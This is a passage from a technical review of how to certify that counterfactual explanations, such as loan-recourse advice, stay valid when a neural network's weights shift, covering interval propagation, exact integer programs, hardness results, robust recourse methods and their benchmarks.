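The upper end combines the highest b, which needs a = 1.1, with the lowest c, which needs a = 0.9. But in any realization, a has one value, and both branches receive it. The output is a times the difference between two products of weights, each in [0.81, 1.21]. That difference is at most 0.4 in magnitude and a is at most 1.1, so the true range is [−0.44, 0.44]. If the output also had an exact bias of 0.5, it would be at least 0.06 in every realization, but propagation would give a lower bound of −0.102, which is too low to prove that the output stays positive.

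The problem remains when δ is smaller. Propagation gives an upper end of 6δ + 2δ³, while the true upper end is 4δ + 4δ². Both shrink with δ, but their ratio rises from 1.37 at δ = 0.1 towards 1.5 as δ approaches 0. Each of the two paths to the output contains three weights, and propagation adds up all six possible changes. The change in the weight into a affects both paths equally and nearly cancels, so only the other four should count.

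Marzari and colleagues warn that propagation can significantly overestimate the range and so reject robust explanations. They attribute this to networks being non-linear and non-convex. In this example, however, every neuron is positive in every realization, so the ReLUs have no effect. The overestimate arises because propagation treats b and c as independent, although both depend on a.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows that layer-by-layer bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers, compared with the true range, even in linear networks. This is called the wrapping effect, a term from the study of dynamical systems, where one encloses a moving set in a new box at every step. Suppose two neurons can each take any value from −1 to 1, and each following layer rotates the pair by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as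 wide. The next layer rotates that box, including its empty corners, and needs a larger one. After eight layers, the values are back in the original square, but the bounds are 16 times too wide. The paper uses fixed weights and an interval of inputs. In an interval network, the intervals in the first layer are enough to start the same process, even for a single input.

### Why the integer program is exact

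The MILP avoids this loss because its variables are the values of the neurons. In the example with a, b and c, its constraints are

0.9 ≤ a ≤ 1.1

0.9a ≤ b ≤ 1.1a

0.9a ≤ c ≤ 1.1a

0.9b − 1.1c ≤ y ≤ 1.1b − 0.9c.

The same a appears in the constraints for b and c. The largest possible y is 1.331 − 0.891 = 0.44, at a = 1.1, b = 1.21 and c = 0.99.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that the constraints are exact for one layer at a time. For a weight box, we need to know that a solution for the whole program corresponds to one network, even though the weights no longer appear in it. We can recover them. Suppose an active neuron has the value x, and its lowest and highest possible totals, given the incoming values in the solution, are L and U. Define

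t = (x − L) / (U − L),

or take t = 0 if L and U are equal. Give each incoming weight the value l + t(u − l), where l and u are the ends of its interval, and do the same for the bias. Because no incoming value is negative, the lower ends of the weights produce L and the upper ends produce U, so these weights produce L + t(U − L) = x. For an inactive neuron, L is zero or less, and setting everything to its lower end makes the ReLU return 0.

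Repeating this for every neuron gives every weight a value, and no weight gets two conflicting values because each leads into only one neuron. These weights form a realization that computes exactly the values in the solution. Conversely, the values that any realization computes satisfy all the constraints. The program therefore describes exactly the computations of the realizations, so some realization reaches the program's minimum for an output or for a difference between two outputs.

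If a test fails because the lower end of an exact output range is below the decision threshold, an actual realization produces that lower end, and the steps above reconstruct its weights. With p = ∞, that realization is also within Δ, so the explanation is definitely not robust. Marzari and colleagues treat robustness as impossible to settle with certainty when the range straddles the threshold, which is correct for loose bounds.

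### The same weight in two places

The argument fails if one weight leads into several neurons. This happens in convolutional layers, which are common in image models and apply one small set of weights at many positions of an image. Suppose two neurons compute w · 1 with the same w in [0.9, 1.1], and the output subtracts one from the other with fixed weights. The output is 0 for every w, but the program gives each neuron its own constraint, 0.9 ≤ x ≤ 1.1, and returns [−0.2, 0.2]. No choice of weights produces either endpoint, because w would have to be 0.9 and 1.1 at once.

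The result is still sound, because networks with independent weights include the ones where the weights agree. But it is no longer complete, so a true property can fail the test. For a known input, we can easily fix this in the first layer by keeping w as a variable. The constraint stays linear because w multiplies a known number. In later layers, w multiplies another neuron's value, so the program is no longer linear.

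Weights also occur twice when a claim concerns two inputs. Suppose a one-weight model gives an applicant the score w · x, with w in [0.9, 1.1], and we want to show that an applicant with x = 1.1 always scores higher than one with x = 1. The difference is 0.1 · w, so it lies between 0.09 and 0.11. Computing the scores separately gives [0.99, 1.21] and [0.9, 1.1], which overlap. For a deeper network, a program that contains both applicants still has this problem, because it needs two copies of the network and the eliminated weights can differ between them.

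### When the box itself is too large

An exact program still solves the problem over the box, which is larger than Δ when p = 1 or 2. The network with a, b and c shows how much interval arithmetic and the box each widen the output range. If the changes to its five weights have a Euclidean length of at most 0.1, the output stays between about −0.20 and 0.20.

| Set of networks | Method | Output range |
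|---|---|---|
| Box, δ = 0.1 | Interval propagation | [−0.602, 0.602] |
| Box, δ = 0.1 | Exact program | [−0.44, 0.44] |
| Euclidean ball, δ = 0.1 | Exact | about [−0.20, 0.20] |

Here the choice of the box loosens the bounds more than the choice of method does, but the box makes the problem easier to solve. Each weight can take any value in its range regardless of the other weights, so we could eliminate the weights neuron by neuron. Under a Euclidean bound, all the weights share one limit on their combined change, so a large change in the first layer leaves less room for change in the last. An optimization program for this bound would have to keep the weights as variables to add up their changes, which would bring back the products of weights and neuron values.

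### What propagation costs

Interval propagation takes little computation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that adding interval matrices takes twice as much computation as adding ordinary ones, and multiplying them takes four times as much. They use an algorithm by Rump that stores each interval as a centre and a radius. One matrix product gives the new centre, and three more, using the absolute values of the centres, give the new radius: centre times radius, radius times centre, and radius times radius. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022), which bounds explanations under changes to inputs and weights, likewise reports that its method takes as much computation as four forward passes.

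The centre-and-radius form is fast, but it loses some precision beyond what propagation already loses. For [0.9, 1.1] · [0.9, 1.1], the centre is 1 and the radius is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.21, so the result is [0.79, 1.21] instead of [0.81, 1.21]. On the network with a, b and c, the output range grows from ±0.602 to ±0.662. Taking the smallest and largest of the four endpoint products avoids this extra loss, but it is less suited to the fast matrix routines that the centre-and-radius form uses.

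Four forward passes through the diabetes classifier take about 5,000 multiplications, while an exact program has to consider 2⁶⁴ patterns in the worst case. Solvers rule out most patterns in bulk, so the worst case is a poor guide to how long a typical case takes.

Between these two extremes, one can cut the weight box into pieces and propagate intervals through each. In the network with a, b and c, only the weight into a needs cutting. With n equal pieces, the largest upper end is 0.44 + 0.162/n, which gives 0.602 for the whole interval, 0.521 for two pieces and about 0.48 for four. Other methods, such as the linear bounds of CROWN, keep track of some dependence without cutting the box.

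Marzari and colleagues describe a general version of the cutting method that halves intervals until each piece lies wholly on one side of the threshold. On a small synthetic network, seven rounds of halving showed that the explanation was robust in about 92% of the pieces and left ten pieces undecided. In a larger network, many weights may need cutting, and each additional weight halved doubles the number of pieces.

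### Encoding a logic puzzle in the weights

Marzari and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether, for a given network, δ, input and threshold, two realizations exist whose outputs are on opposite sides of the threshold. A yes answer is easy to check by running the input through both realizations. This puts the problem in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

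Finding the two realizations is hard because a logic problem called 3-SAT can be translated into it. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Any problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, so a fast method for finding the two realizations would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

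An earlier proof for ordinary networks encodes truth values in the network's inputs. Here the input is fixed, so the weights must encode them instead. For each variable, the construction sends a fixed value of 1 through a weight whose interval contains 0 and δ, and then through a weight that can equal 1/δ. The result is 0 (false) when the first weight is 0, and δ · 1/δ = 1 (true) when it is δ. With δ = 0.05, the second weight is 20, and changing the first weight by only 0.05 switches the variable from false to true.

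The result then goes to every clause that contains the variable. Where the formula negates the variable, a small subnetwork first swaps 0 and 1. Each clause adds its three values and caps the sum at 1, so it outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1.

Weights can also take values between 0 and δ, which would make a variable neither true nor false. For example, the formula "(a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a)" is contradictory, but at a = 0.5 the terms in each clause sum to 1.5, and both clauses would count as satisfied. The construction therefore adds another subnetwork for each variable, the discretizer, which can output 1 only if the variable is exactly 0 or 1.

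With n variables and m clauses, the final output is

(sum of the n discretizers) + (sum of the m clauses) − (n + m) + 1/2.

No discretizer or clause exceeds 1, so the output reaches the threshold of 1/2 only if all of them equal 1. That requires weights that correspond to a satisfying assignment. If the formula has no such assignment, every realization stays below 1/2.

The remaining weights also have intervals of width 2δ, either [1 − 2δ, 1] or [−1 − 2δ, −1], since the box allows every weight to move. This makes the truth values slightly inexact. Marzari and colleagues require δ < 2/25 so that the error cannot make a false clause look true. At δ = 0.05, a false clause gives at most 0.405 and a true one gives at least 0.79.

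An exact answer is hard to compute because it must account for the dependence that interval propagation ignores. In a realization, a variable has one value, and every clause containing it uses that value. Propagation would give both a and "not a" the range [0, 1], so both clauses of the contradictory formula could reach 1 and the result would be that the output might reach the threshold. An exact method has to rule this out, which for a general formula means solving the logic problem.

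The hardness result concerns the worst case, and the network constructed for the proof looks nothing like a trained classifier. That network needs several layers, because interval propagation is already exact for one hidden layer and one output. The result also implies that robustness is harder to prove than to disprove. One failing realization shows that an explanation is not robust, but some robust explanations have no short proof of robustness unless NP equals its complementary class co-NP, which most researchers doubt. Because the problem is hard, Marzari and colleagues sample realizations.

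### Shared weights make the exact question harder

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies a broader version of the question, motivated by faults in the memory that stores a network's parameters. Each parameter has its own interval, the input may vary too, and the question is whether some combination of parameter values and inputs produces an output in an unsafe region. Wurm keeps the stored parameters separate from the connections that use them, so one parameter can serve several connections.

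If two connections may share a parameter, the problem is complete for ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals), the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class includes NP, and researchers generally expect it to be larger. The result holds even if every neuron outputs its total without applying a ReLU. With fixed weights, by contrast, such a network is a linear function, and the usual verification questions about it can be answered quickly with linear programming.

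The proof encodes equations such as v · w = 1 using the network's weights. Suppose two neurons have the values v and w, each set by its own weight on an input of 1. A third weight q leads from v to a new neuron, whose value is q · v. The same weight also leads from the input to another neuron, whose value is q. The unsafe region is the set of outputs where q = w and q · v = 1, which together imply v · w = 1. Sums are easier because the region can directly require one neuron to equal the sum of two others. These two kinds of equation are enough to encode any problem in ∃ℝ.

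The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if the interval widths shrink as any fixed inverse power of the number of parameters. For ReLU networks, Wurm also proves that certifying safety for all parameters in the box is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ, so no MILP of reasonable size can capture the problem exactly unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

The construction fails without sharing. The second use of q makes its value available to the output condition. Without it, q · v = 1 only requires that some number in q's interval be the inverse of v. Wurm leaves the complexity of the case without sharing open and asks for either a hardness proof or an upper bound.

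For boxes, the problem without sharing is in NP because the weights can be eliminated. After guessing which neurons are active and which inputs are negative, we swap the ends of the weight intervals for each negative input. All the constraints are then linear, so linear programming can solve them quickly, and the recovery step turns any solution back into a realization. For ReLU networks, the reduction by Marzari and colleagues shows that the problem is also NP-hard.

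Wurm warns people who build verification tools that uncertain parameters put a problem outside what MILP-based verifiers can handle exactly. This warning is broader than the theorem. It holds for convolutional networks, but a fully connected network with an independent interval for each weight has an exact MILP of ordinary size. The intervals must be independent because arbitrary linear constraints on the parameters could force two weights to be equal, and the harder result would then apply again even when each weight has only one connection.

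### Random noise does not remove the hardness

Both hardness proofs use carefully arranged weights, so they don't rule out that hard networks are rare and that a small random change would make them easy to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines this possibility for ordinary verification, where the weights are fixed and the question is whether any input in a box pushes the output above a limit. An adversary chooses a network, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise, clipped to [−2, 2] and rounded. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every such starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly.

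The proof again starts from 3-SAT, but with formulas that either have a satisfying assignment or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Four ReLUs per clause give a network whose highest output is a third of the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. For m clauses, this output is m/60 above the limit in the first case and at least m/60 below it in the second. The total noise from all the parameters also grows roughly in proportion to m, but at a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) it stays smaller than this margin. The chance that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.03% for 64 clauses. The proof would not work with formulas whose best assignment leaves only one clause false, because the margin would stay the same as m increased while the total noise grew.

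In this theorem, noise is added once, before verification, and the input is the unknown, whereas in an interval network the weights are unknown during verification. The theorem matters for interval networks when the input is also a range. Soltanalian's networks have one hidden layer and one output, so for a single input, interval propagation would bound all their realizations exactly. Over a box of inputs, checking even one randomly perturbed network can be hard. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually this hard to check, and the theorem does not rule out fast methods for networks with few inputs or few neurons that can switch between active and inactive.

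## Testing whether a loan applicant's advice survives retraining

A bank's model rejects a loan application from an unemployed 25-year-old with a low credit rating. The bank tells the applicant that a medium rating would have been enough, with everything else unchanged. The applicant spends a year improving the rating and applies again. By then the bank has retrained its model, and the new model rejects the improved application too.

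Jiang and colleagues use a case like this to motivate their 2022 paper. The bank could promise to honour its old advice even if the new model rejects the application, but they note that this may harm the bank. It would be lending to people whom its current model rates as bad risks. Without such a promise, the bank may be liable for contradicting itself. They propose instead that the bank give advice only if every network in Δ would approve the changed application.

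### Why the nearest explanation fails

Most methods for finding a counterfactual explanation look for the approved input x′ that takes the least effort to reach from the original input x:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to M(x′) = 1.

Here M is the model's decision, 1 means approval, and d is a distance. d is usually the L1 distance, which adds up the changes to the features after scaling them to a common range. It favours explanations that change only a few features.

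If the features can take any value in a range, the nearest explanation x′ lies exactly on the decision boundary. If x′ scored above the approval threshold, we could move it slightly back towards x and it would still be approved, because a network's score changes continuously with its input. That point would be nearer to x, so x′ would not be the nearest explanation.

An explanation on the boundary fails if retraining lowers the output neuron's bias by any amount, because the score then drops below the threshold. Only this one parameter changes, so the p-distance equals the size of the drop for every p, and a small enough drop belongs to Δ for any δ > 0. The explanation would therefore fail even if the box were no larger than Δ.

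Categorical features are an exception. If a credit rating can only be low, medium or high, the smallest possible change to it may move the applicant well past the decision boundary, which gives the explanation some margin.

### Three possible outcomes

To test an explanation, Jiang and colleagues compute bounds on the score that the current network's interval abstraction gives to x′. In their 2024 paper, the interval network assigns class 1 if the whole range of scores is at or above the threshold, assigns class 0 if the whole range is below it, and otherwise leaves the class undefined. The explanation is Δ-robust only if the interval network assigns class 1, so an undefined result counts as a failure even if almost every network in the box would approve the application.

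For a classifier with one output, the test takes one MILP, which finds the lowest score before the sigmoid and compares it with 0.

The 2024 paper illustrates the test on a model without hidden layers, whose score is x₂ − x₁. We can read x₁ as debt and x₂ as income, both scaled to between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1 and no bias, the score ranges from 0.9x₂ − 1.1x₁ to 1.1x₂ − 0.9x₁.

| Debt | Income | Original score | Range of scores | Outcome |
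|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | [−0.32, −0.08] | rejected |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | [−0.14, 0.14] | undefined |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.16 | [0.004, 0.316] | approved |

The first row is the applicant. The second is a nearest explanation, which lies on the boundary and fails the test. The paper lists this row's result as class 0, but the class is undefined by the paper's own definition. The third row is Δ-robust, but it requires the applicant to raise their income by 0.36 instead of 0.2.

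With more than two classes, an explanation passes if the lowest score of the desired class is at least as high as the highest score of every other class. In the paper's example, the three scores are h₁ − h₂, 0.5h₂ and h₂ − h₁, where h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂). The original network puts the input [2, 2] in the second class, and the proposed explanation for the first class is [3, 1]. If all the weights can move by 0.05, including those that are zero, the three scores for [3, 1] have the ranges [1.40, 2.60], [0.20, 0.82] and [−2.60, −1.40]. The explanation passes because the lowest score for the first class, 1.40, exceeds the highest score for any other class, 0.82. As the previous section showed, comparing separate ranges can also fail an explanation that every realization puts in the desired class.

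### When the original decision changes too

The test covers only x′, but a shift may also change the decision on the original application x. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2022 that robustness is then vacuous, because the applicant no longer needs an explanation. They therefore required the interval network to reject x as well, and called Δ sound for x if it does. This use of "sound" concerns the applicant and the set of shifts, and is unrelated to the soundness of a verification method.

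The 2024 paper makes this requirement optional. An explanation that meets it is strictly Δ-robust. In the debt and income example, the applicant's whole range of scores is below zero, so the explanation with an income of 0.86 is strictly Δ-robust. But an applicant with a debt of 0.7 and an income of 0.6 can score as high as 0.66 − 0.63 = 0.03, so some network in the box approves the application as it stands, and no explanation for it can be strictly Δ-robust. The strict version thus excludes the people who came closest to getting the loan. Jiang and colleagues point out that many practical uses don't need the strict version.

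*Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) considers only the shifted models that preserve the original decision. In its example, a linear model with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −2 gives the input (4, 1) a score of 1 and the explanation (−4, −1) a score of −5, which is negative as required. The intervals also contain a model with weights −1 and −3 and a bias of 0, which gives the explanation a score of 7, so the explanation fails the ordinary test. But that model gives the original input a score of −7, which reverses the original decision, so the paper excludes it.

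The explanation is robust if we consider only models that keep the original decision for the input. The explanation is the input with its signs reversed, so if the input's weighted sum is s, the explanation's is −s. With a bias b of zero or less, a model that keeps the original decision has s + b ≥ 0, so s ≥ −b ≥ 0. The explanation's score, −s + b, is therefore zero or less.

This version certifies more explanations, but I doubt that it gives a loan applicant the right guarantee. An applicant who follows the advice reapplies with x′, not x. If the new model would have approved x but rejects x′, they lose the loan because they followed the advice, and the restriction excludes such models.

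### How standard methods fared

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues tested explanations on four datasets: German credit applications, loans from the US Small Business Administration (SBA), diabetes diagnoses, and air pollution measurements (no2). They split the credit and SBA datasets into data from before and after a known shift, and shuffled and halved the other two. They trained a network on the first part of each dataset and used the second for retraining. For each dataset, they looked for the largest δ at which at least 50 test inputs kept their original class throughout the box. This gave 0.11 for diabetes and SBA, 0.05 for credit and 0.02 for no2. They then generated 50 explanations per method and counted how many were Δ-robust as δ rose from zero to this maximum.

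Three of the methods were not designed for robustness. The first, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), uses gradient descent to trade off the model's score against distance. The second, Proto, also uses gradient descent but steers towards typical members of the desired class. The third uses a MILP to find the nearest explanation exactly.

At least 90% of each method's explanations were valid for the original network, except on the credit data, where only 24% of Proto's were. But the certified shares had fallen to zero by a tenth of the largest δ, which on the diabetes data is a change of 0.011 per parameter. This is expected from the boundary argument for the MILP method. The result is more informative for the gradient methods, since nothing forces them to stop on the boundary. However, Jiang and colleagues had lowered the target score for Wachter's method to get closer explanations,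 which also reduces its margin.

The test can also filter explanations. A method called DiCE produces several different explanations per person, and in one experiment it generated 20 for each of five rejected applicants. As δ increased, fewer of the 100 explanations passed. A bank could show an applicant only those that pass at the δ it expects from retraining.

### ROAR, a heuristic built for robustness

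The fourth method in the comparison was ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse), by Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*. "Recourse" is advice on how to obtain a different decision. ROAR looks for the x′ that minimises

(largest loss at x′ over all shifts in Δ) + λ · d(x, x′),

where the loss is high when the model is far from approving x′, and λ sets the weight given to distance. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the shift that does the most damage to the current x′, and then moves x′ slightly to improve its score under that shift without going too far from x.

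For a linear model and a box, the worst shift moves every weight by δ in the direction that lowers the score. The worst score is therefore the original score minus δ times the sum of the features' absolute values, minus another δ if the bias can move. For a debt of 0.7 and an income of 0.86, this gives 0.16 − 0.1 · 1.56 = 0.004, as in the table.

For a neural network, ROAR fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the applicant, using a method called LIME, then shifts that model's coefficients. This loses the guarantee, because the linear model may fit the network badly and moving its few coefficients by 0.1 is not equivalent to moving each of the network's weights by 0.1.

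Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on real changes in data. On neural networks, it did much better than Wachter's method, at a higher cost.

| Change in the data | Valid on the new model: Wachter | Valid on the new model: ROAR | Distance: Wachter | Distance: ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected coding errors (German credit) | 47% | 72% | 0.55 | 1.83 |
| Later years (SBA loans) | 52% | 97% | 3.78 | 4.90 |
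| Another school (student grades) | 48% | 97% | 10.09 | 21.05 |

On the German credit data, 22% of ROAR's explanations were already invalid on the original network.

In the 2022 tests by Jiang and colleagues, ROAR had a higher certified share than the three standard methods, but the share fell as δ grew. On the original network, 62% to 88% of its explanations were valid. The comparison was somewhat unfair to ROAR because the tests used its default settings. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues used an implementation that was easier to tune, and 95% to 100% of ROAR's explanations were certified even at the larger of two values of δ. But their distances were 4 to 17 times those of the best certified method.

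Other researchers found the same problem in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024). On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, ROAR's average distance on a neural network exceeded the distance between the two most distant people in the data. Hardly anyone could follow such advice, even if it is robust.

### Repeating a method at growing distance

The simplest way to get certified explanations is to repeat an existing method until an explanation passes the test. After each failure, Jiang and colleagues change a setting of the method so that the next explanation can be further away. They stop when an explanation passes or they reach a limit on the number of attempts. With the MILP method, they require a higher score from the original network each time, in steps of 0.2 up to 20. The MILP method took 35 attempts on average, compared with 25 for Wachter's method and 6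 for Proto.

The loop is incomplete because it may reach its limit even when a certified explanation exists. The 2022 version then reports failure, while the 2024 version returns the last explanation it tried, without a certificate.

Counterfactuals certified to stay valid when the model's parameters change are farther from the original input than uncertified ones. The table shows the results on the diabetes data for δ = 0.11. "Valid after retraining" is the share of counterfactuals for which a network retrained on both halves of the data still gives the desired outcome.

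| Base method | Distance before | Distance with the loop | Valid after retraining, before | Valid after retraining, with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0% | 100% |
| Proto | 0.063 | 0.104 | 18% | 96% |
| MILP | 0.049 | 0.212 | 0% | 100% |

The MILP method's distance more than quadrupled, going from the shortest to the longest. Its explanations also became less realistic. Jiang and colleagues scored each explanation +1 if it resembled the training data and −1 if it was an outlier, and the average fell from 0.96 to −0.48, which means the share of outliers rose from 2% to 74%. The distance grew less on the other datasets, from 0.032 to 0.059 on no2, from 0.007 to 0.018 on SBA and from 0.024 to 0.031 on credit.

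The loop's effect on validity after retraining varied more than the 68 to 100% increase reported in the paper's text. On the SBA data, Wachter's method stayed at 92%. On the credit data, the MILP method rose from 74% to 100%, but Proto rose only from 22% to 30% because it rarely found a valid explanation to begin with.

Part of the extra distance arises because the loop requires a higher score from the original network rather than from the worst network in the box. In the original model, reducing debt by 0.1 raises the score as much as increasing income by 0.1. In the worst model, each unit of debt lowers the score by 1.1, while each unit of income raises it by only 0.9. The applicant with a debt of 0.7 and an income of 0.5 can therefore get a certificate by reducing debt by about 0.29 or by raising income by about 0.36. The original score alone gives no basis for choosing the smaller change.

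### Searching the training data

The 2024 paper adds RNCE (Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations), which searches the training data for the person nearest to the applicant whom the current model approves and whose features pass the Δ-robustness test. That person's features become the explanation. An optional last step moves from this point back towards the applicant in increments of 5% of the distance and keeps a closer point if it also passes.

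Jiang and colleagues call RNCE complete when the training data contain at least one point that passes the test for the desired class, because it then always finds a certified explanation. If no training point passes, RNCE finds nothing, even if a certified explanation exists elsewhere. Failure becomes more likely as δ grows, since fewer points pass.

The ordinary test does not depend on who is asking, so a bank can test all its training points in advance and store those that pass in a search tree. For the Adult dataset (census records with an income label), preparing the tree took about a minute, and answering 100 requests then took 0.002 seconds. Without preparation, answering the same 100 requests took 8 seconds, but producing explanations for all roughly 15,500 people in the undesired class took 22 minutes.

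RNCE can return only training points and points on the way to them. Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, search a whole region instead. Their method, PROPLACE, allows any weighted average of the applicant and several of the nearest certified training points. It alternates between two optimisation problems. The first finds the nearest point in the region that every network on a list approves, where the list initially contains only the current network. The second finds the network in the weight box that gives this point the lowest score. If that network also approves the point, the search ends. Otherwise, the network joins the list. PROPLACE is complete under the same condition as RNCE. The paper presents the search for the worst network as a MILP, but the formulation keeps the weights as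 variables, so it multiplies variables together from the second layer on. Eliminating the weights and recovering them from the solution, as in the previous section, would make it linear. On 50 inputs from each of four datasets, all of PROPLACE's explanations were certified and stayed valid on 20 retrained networks. Their average distances from the inputs (0.039 to 0.058) were similar to those of the MILP loop (0.024 to 0.059), but they were much closer to the training data.

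### The 2024 benchmark

Jiang and colleagues compared eleven methods on Adult, COMPAS and two credit datasets (Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, which covers home equity loans). They drew 20 test inputs from each dataset and repeated this five times. They also tested whether the explanations survive in practice by running them through 15 retrained networks. They trained some of these networks from scratch on more data, some on 99% of the old data, and fine-tuned others on a little new data.

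The table gives the lowest and highest averages over the four datasets. The certified methods aimed for δ = 0.02. The outlier score compares how crowded the data are around an explanation with how crowded they are around its neighbours. A score near 1 is normal, and the PROPLACE paper treats scores above 1.5 as a sign of an outlier. MCE is the MILP method that finds the nearest explanation, and MCE-R is MCE used in the loop.

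| Method | Valid after retraining | Certified at δ = 0.02 | Distance | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | 22–63% | 0% | 0.009–0.019 | 1.40–1.79 |
| Nearest training point | 36–89% | 0–22% | 0.028–0.053 | 1.05–1.34 |
| RBR | 59–100% | 0–62% | 0.025–0.038 | 1.08–1.55 |
| ST-CE | 99–100% | 20–92% | 0.039–0.078 | 1.04–1.27 |
| ROAR | 99–100% | 98–100% | 0.199–0.877 | 6.94–23.1 |
| MCE-R | 100% | 100% | 0.021–0.035 | 1.48–1.94 |
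| RNCE with the last step | 100% | 100% | 0.035–0.080 | 1.04–1.36 |

According to *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025), RBR (Robust Bayesian Recourse) targets shifts in the data rather than in the model. ST-CE picks training points around which the model is confident.

MCE-R gives the shortest certified advice, and RNCE's advice describes an applicant who looks more like a real person. ST-CE is the most interesting comparison for deciding whether the certificate is worth computing. Its explanations survived practically all the retraining, at about the same distance as RNCE's, although many of them failed the test. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that ordinary retraining will overturn the advice. RNCE adds a guarantee for every network in the box, including those not yet trained.

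Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger values of δ, between 0.04 and 0.091 depending on the dataset. (A later section discusses how they chose δ and whether retrained networks stay within it.) MCE-R and RNCE still certified all their explanations, but MCE-R's distance on Adult rose from 0.021 to 0.051, compared with 0.009 for the uncertified MCE, and its outlier scores rose to between 1.86 and 3.04. The loop around Wachter's method certified none of its explanations on Adult and 67% on COMPAS, probably because gradient descent got stuck in local optima.

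The running time also depends strongly on δ. These are the times in seconds for 20 explanations, with RNCE run without preparation or its last step.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Give Me Some Credit | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| ROAR | 20 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| MCE-R, δ = 0.02 | 19 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 13 |
| MCE-R, larger δ | 37 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 19 |
| RNCE, δ = 0.02 | 16 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 33 |
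| RNCE, larger δ | 218 | 48 | 163 | 671 |

RNCE slows down at a larger δ because more of the nearest training points fail, and each failure requires solving another MILP. The loop around Proto was even slower, taking up to 32 minutes. Marzari and colleagues avoid the MILPs by sampling networks from the box, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

The paper tests RNCE on two datasets with three classes each. On the Iris flower data, the nearest training points stayed valid in 75% of cases after retraining, and none were certified. RNCE reached 100% on both measures and increased the distance only from 0.393 to 0.438. On California house prices, validity rose from 18% to 100% and the distance from 0.032 to 0.053.

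### What has been tested, and the RobustX library

All these experiments use small models and tabular data. Jiang and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer in 2022 and two in 2024, and those in the 2024 binary benchmark had fewer than 900 parameters. In 2024 they also tested logistic regression, where RNCE again gave much shorter advice than ROAR (0.060 instead of 0.265 on Adult, for example). The method extends to any model that a MILP can represent exactly. Running it requires access to the model's parameters, and RNCE also requires the training data, so a bank can certify its own advice but an applicant cannot check it.

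Better solvers may help with larger networks. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that MILP solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware, but they still consider scalability an important challenge. In the worst case, each additional hidden neuron doubles the number of patterns, so a millionfold speed-up makes up for only about 20 more neurons.

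*RobustX* (Jiang, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library that offers many of these methods through one interface. The library contains nine methods for robust explanations, including MCE-R, RNCE, PROPLACE, ROAR, ST-CE and the sampling method, and four ordinary ones for comparison. It accepts models from scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch. Users can also supply explanations generated elsewhere and run only the tests, which include the Δ-robustness test and its sampling version.

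The paper's example benchmark uses radar data with 34 features, a network with eight hidden neurons, and δ = 0.005. RNCE certified all 102 explanations in 3.9 seconds, and PROPLACE certified them all in 12.9 seconds. MCE-R took 137.6 seconds and certified only 64.8%, although it had certified everything in the 2024 benchmark. The library ran every method with its default settings, and the loop in MCE-R depends on the limit and step size for raising the required score.

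## Sampling networks from the intervals

The certified methods of the previous section solve an integer program for nearly every explanation they test, which limits them to small networks. Because the exact problem is NP-complete, Marzari and colleagues replace the solver with random sampling. Their method, APΔS (Approximate Plausible Δ-Shift), draws networks uniformly from the weight box and runs the explanation through each one. It accepts the explanation if every sampled network gives the desired decision.

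The lowest and highest outputs in the sample form a range inside the true output range, while interval propagation gives a range that contains it. Interval propagation can therefore reject an explanation that is valid for every realization if its bounds are loose. Sampling can accept an explanation that fails for some realizations if the sample misses them, but it never rejects a Δ-robust explanation, because it rejects only after finding a network in the box that gives the wrong decision.

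### How many networks to draw

Suppose a fraction r of all realizations approve an explanation. A random network from the box approves it with probability r, and n independent draws all approve it with probability rⁿ. If r is below a target R, this probability is below Rⁿ, so the test has a chance of less than Rⁿ of accepting an explanation that misses the target. The confidence is α = 1 − Rⁿ, and solving for n gives

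n = ln(1 − α) / ln R.

For α = 0.999 and R = 0.995, n is −6.908 / −0.005013, or about 1,378. If the explanation is valid for all 1,378 sampled networks, then with confidence 0.999 it is invalid for at most 0.005 of the realizations (one in 200). Marzari and colleagues misprint this fraction as 0.05, ten times too large. *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of their paper, repeats the misprint.

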